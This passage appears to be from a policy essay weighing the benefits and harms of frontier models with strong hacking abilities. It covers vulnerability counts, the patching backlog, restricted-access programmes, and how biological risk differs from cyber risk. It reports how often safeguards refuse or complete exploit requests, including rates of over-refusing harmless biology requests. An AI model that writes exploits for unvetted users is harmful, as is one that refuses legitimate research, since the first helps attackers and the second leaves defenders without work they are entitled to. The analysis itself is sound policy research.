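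The published standard is also vague. "Robustly prevent" could mean stopping 99% of attackers or 99.99%. OpenAI described what the safeguards had to achieve in the same post where it announced that they were sufficient for release. Outsiders could have checked that decision more easily against a standard published in 2025. The post is good evidence that OpenAI delayed its work and strengthened its safeguards, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI followed the halt rule.

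### What defenders found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

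Anthropic also searched for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check many of these findings before Anthropic reports them. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed that the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed (Anthropic, 2026). For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a code derived from the details and releases the details later. Anyone can then check that the details match the code, which makes it hard for Anthropic to alter a finding after publishing the code.

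Claims about AI finding security flaws are easier to check than most claims about AI's benefits, but outsiders have had reason to doubt them. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that Anthropic claimed 88 security advisories while its public list had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks. The gap may be partly because Anthropic waits for a disclosure period to end before it names a flaw.

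Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and exploited it, so even an accurate count of repairs doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Converting 10,000 flaws into an estimate of damage avoided would require guessing how many of them criminals would have exploited. Anthropic gives one example of an averted loss, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

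### What attackers could do

Evidence about harm is even thinner. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on two simulated cyberattacks with many steps. Anthropic's May update cites the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. This is strong evidence of ability, but it does not show how often a criminal would get such help despite the safeguards, or how well a company's staff would respond to a real attack.

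Nobody appears to have published a count of attacks that people have carried out with Mythos or Astra. The best-documented harm from a model's hacking ability, the breach of Hugging Face, came from a developer's own test. Victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used, and attackers have no reason to tell them. Defenders, however, publish many of their successes, so a developer that relied only on recorded cases would probably overstate the net benefit.

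### Whether defenders repair flaws fast enough

Finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's figures for open-source software to a security mailing list on 22 May, so readers can see how they changed over the next five months.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic had reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
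| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known fix | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled. Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week during this period, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

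The gap exists partly because many of the reports are recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

The true position is probably somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they may decide some flaws don't matter. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without the usual outside check, so some may be false alarms. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average.

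Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing software, Anthropic's customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week, although these may have been less serious. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so defenders can get part of the benefit without a more dangerous model.

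A published fix also has to reach users, and the dashboard does not track that. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. OpenAI tested Astra on a similar task, ExploitBench, which gives the model a description of a known flaw in a browser component, along with the fix, and requires it to write an exploit. Astra got a perfect score, though OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training.

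Suppose that half of the computers still at risk install a given fix every 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to write an exploit, a quarter of the computers are still exposed when they finish. If a model lets them do it in one day, 98% are still exposed. Better attack tools can therefore increase the damage from flaws for which defenders have already released a fix.

Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they sell the software. It worries more about the period before then, when people find flaws faster than they fix them. In June 2026 it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, defenders' head start could end between December 2026 and June 2027, with thousands of known flaws still unfixed.

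### Why restricted access is not netting

Netting means accepting a harm for the sake of a larger gain. Restricted access is an attempt to keep most of the gain while preventing most of the harm, by giving the capability only to people who are likely to use it well. The invented figures below show the difference for a model with strong hacking abilities.

| Who gets the hacking abilities | Damage prevented a year | Damage caused a year | Net gain |
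|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 200 selected defenders | $210 million | $10 million | $200 million |

A developer that compared only the first two rows would release the model to everyone and accept $200 million of damage. The option in the third row has a higher net gain and causes far less harm, so supporters and opponents of netting could both choose it.

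They would disagree again if the selected defenders prevented only $60 million of damage, perhaps because most of the vulnerable software belonged to other people. The net gain would then be $50 million with restricted access and $100 million with a public release. Netting would favour the public release, but a regulator that capped the damage caused at, say, $50 million would still forbid it.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra's help depended heavily on the user's access. The standard form of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue, it also completed all of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary cyber requests, so even approved users do not get unlimited help.

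Restricting access still requires some weighing of benefits against risks. A partner's employee could misuse the model, or a thief could take over an approved account, which is one of the threats OpenAI plans for. Both companies accepted that smaller risk because they wanted defenders to have the model. They also chose which defenders would get access, and a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may have a strong claim to the model but no easy way to get it.

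The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations in the programme. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the programme by June. If each organisation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance a year of leaking its access, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 18% with 200 organisations and almost 100% with 200,000. With 200,000, the developer would have to rely on other safeguards, much as it would after a public release.

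### Why biology may be different

The argument for giving defenders a head start depends on how easily they can turn it into protection. Once an engineer has fixed a software flaw, the fix can be copied for almost nothing and removes the flaw from every computer that installs it. When a scientist learns how a new pathogen might spread, someone still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it before anyone is protected. OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that a new pathogen of the most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards".

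A single leak from a restricted programme could matter much more in biology than in cybersecurity, because a company can often restore its files after a cyberattack but deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. The benefits are also harder to compare with the harms in biology. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often look for the same flaws, and repairing one removes an opportunity for attack. Most medical research, by contrast, does nothing to prevent a biological attack. A new cancer drug would save lives, but a developer that used it to justify a higher risk of a pandemic would be offsetting harm to one group with benefits to another.

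Restricted access can still work for biology. OpenAI, which rates Astra High but not Critical in this area, has a separate programme that gives vetted life-science organisations help it refuses to other users. Wider safeguards do hinder research. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. A vetting programme can give scientists some of the help these safeguards block without offering it to everyone.

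The comparison with cybersecurity is closest where biological defences are software. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If a model helped such a company find a weakness in its screening software, the company could fix it and distribute the fix quickly. The fix would make dangerous material harder to obtain, but it would not protect people from a pathogen that had already been released.
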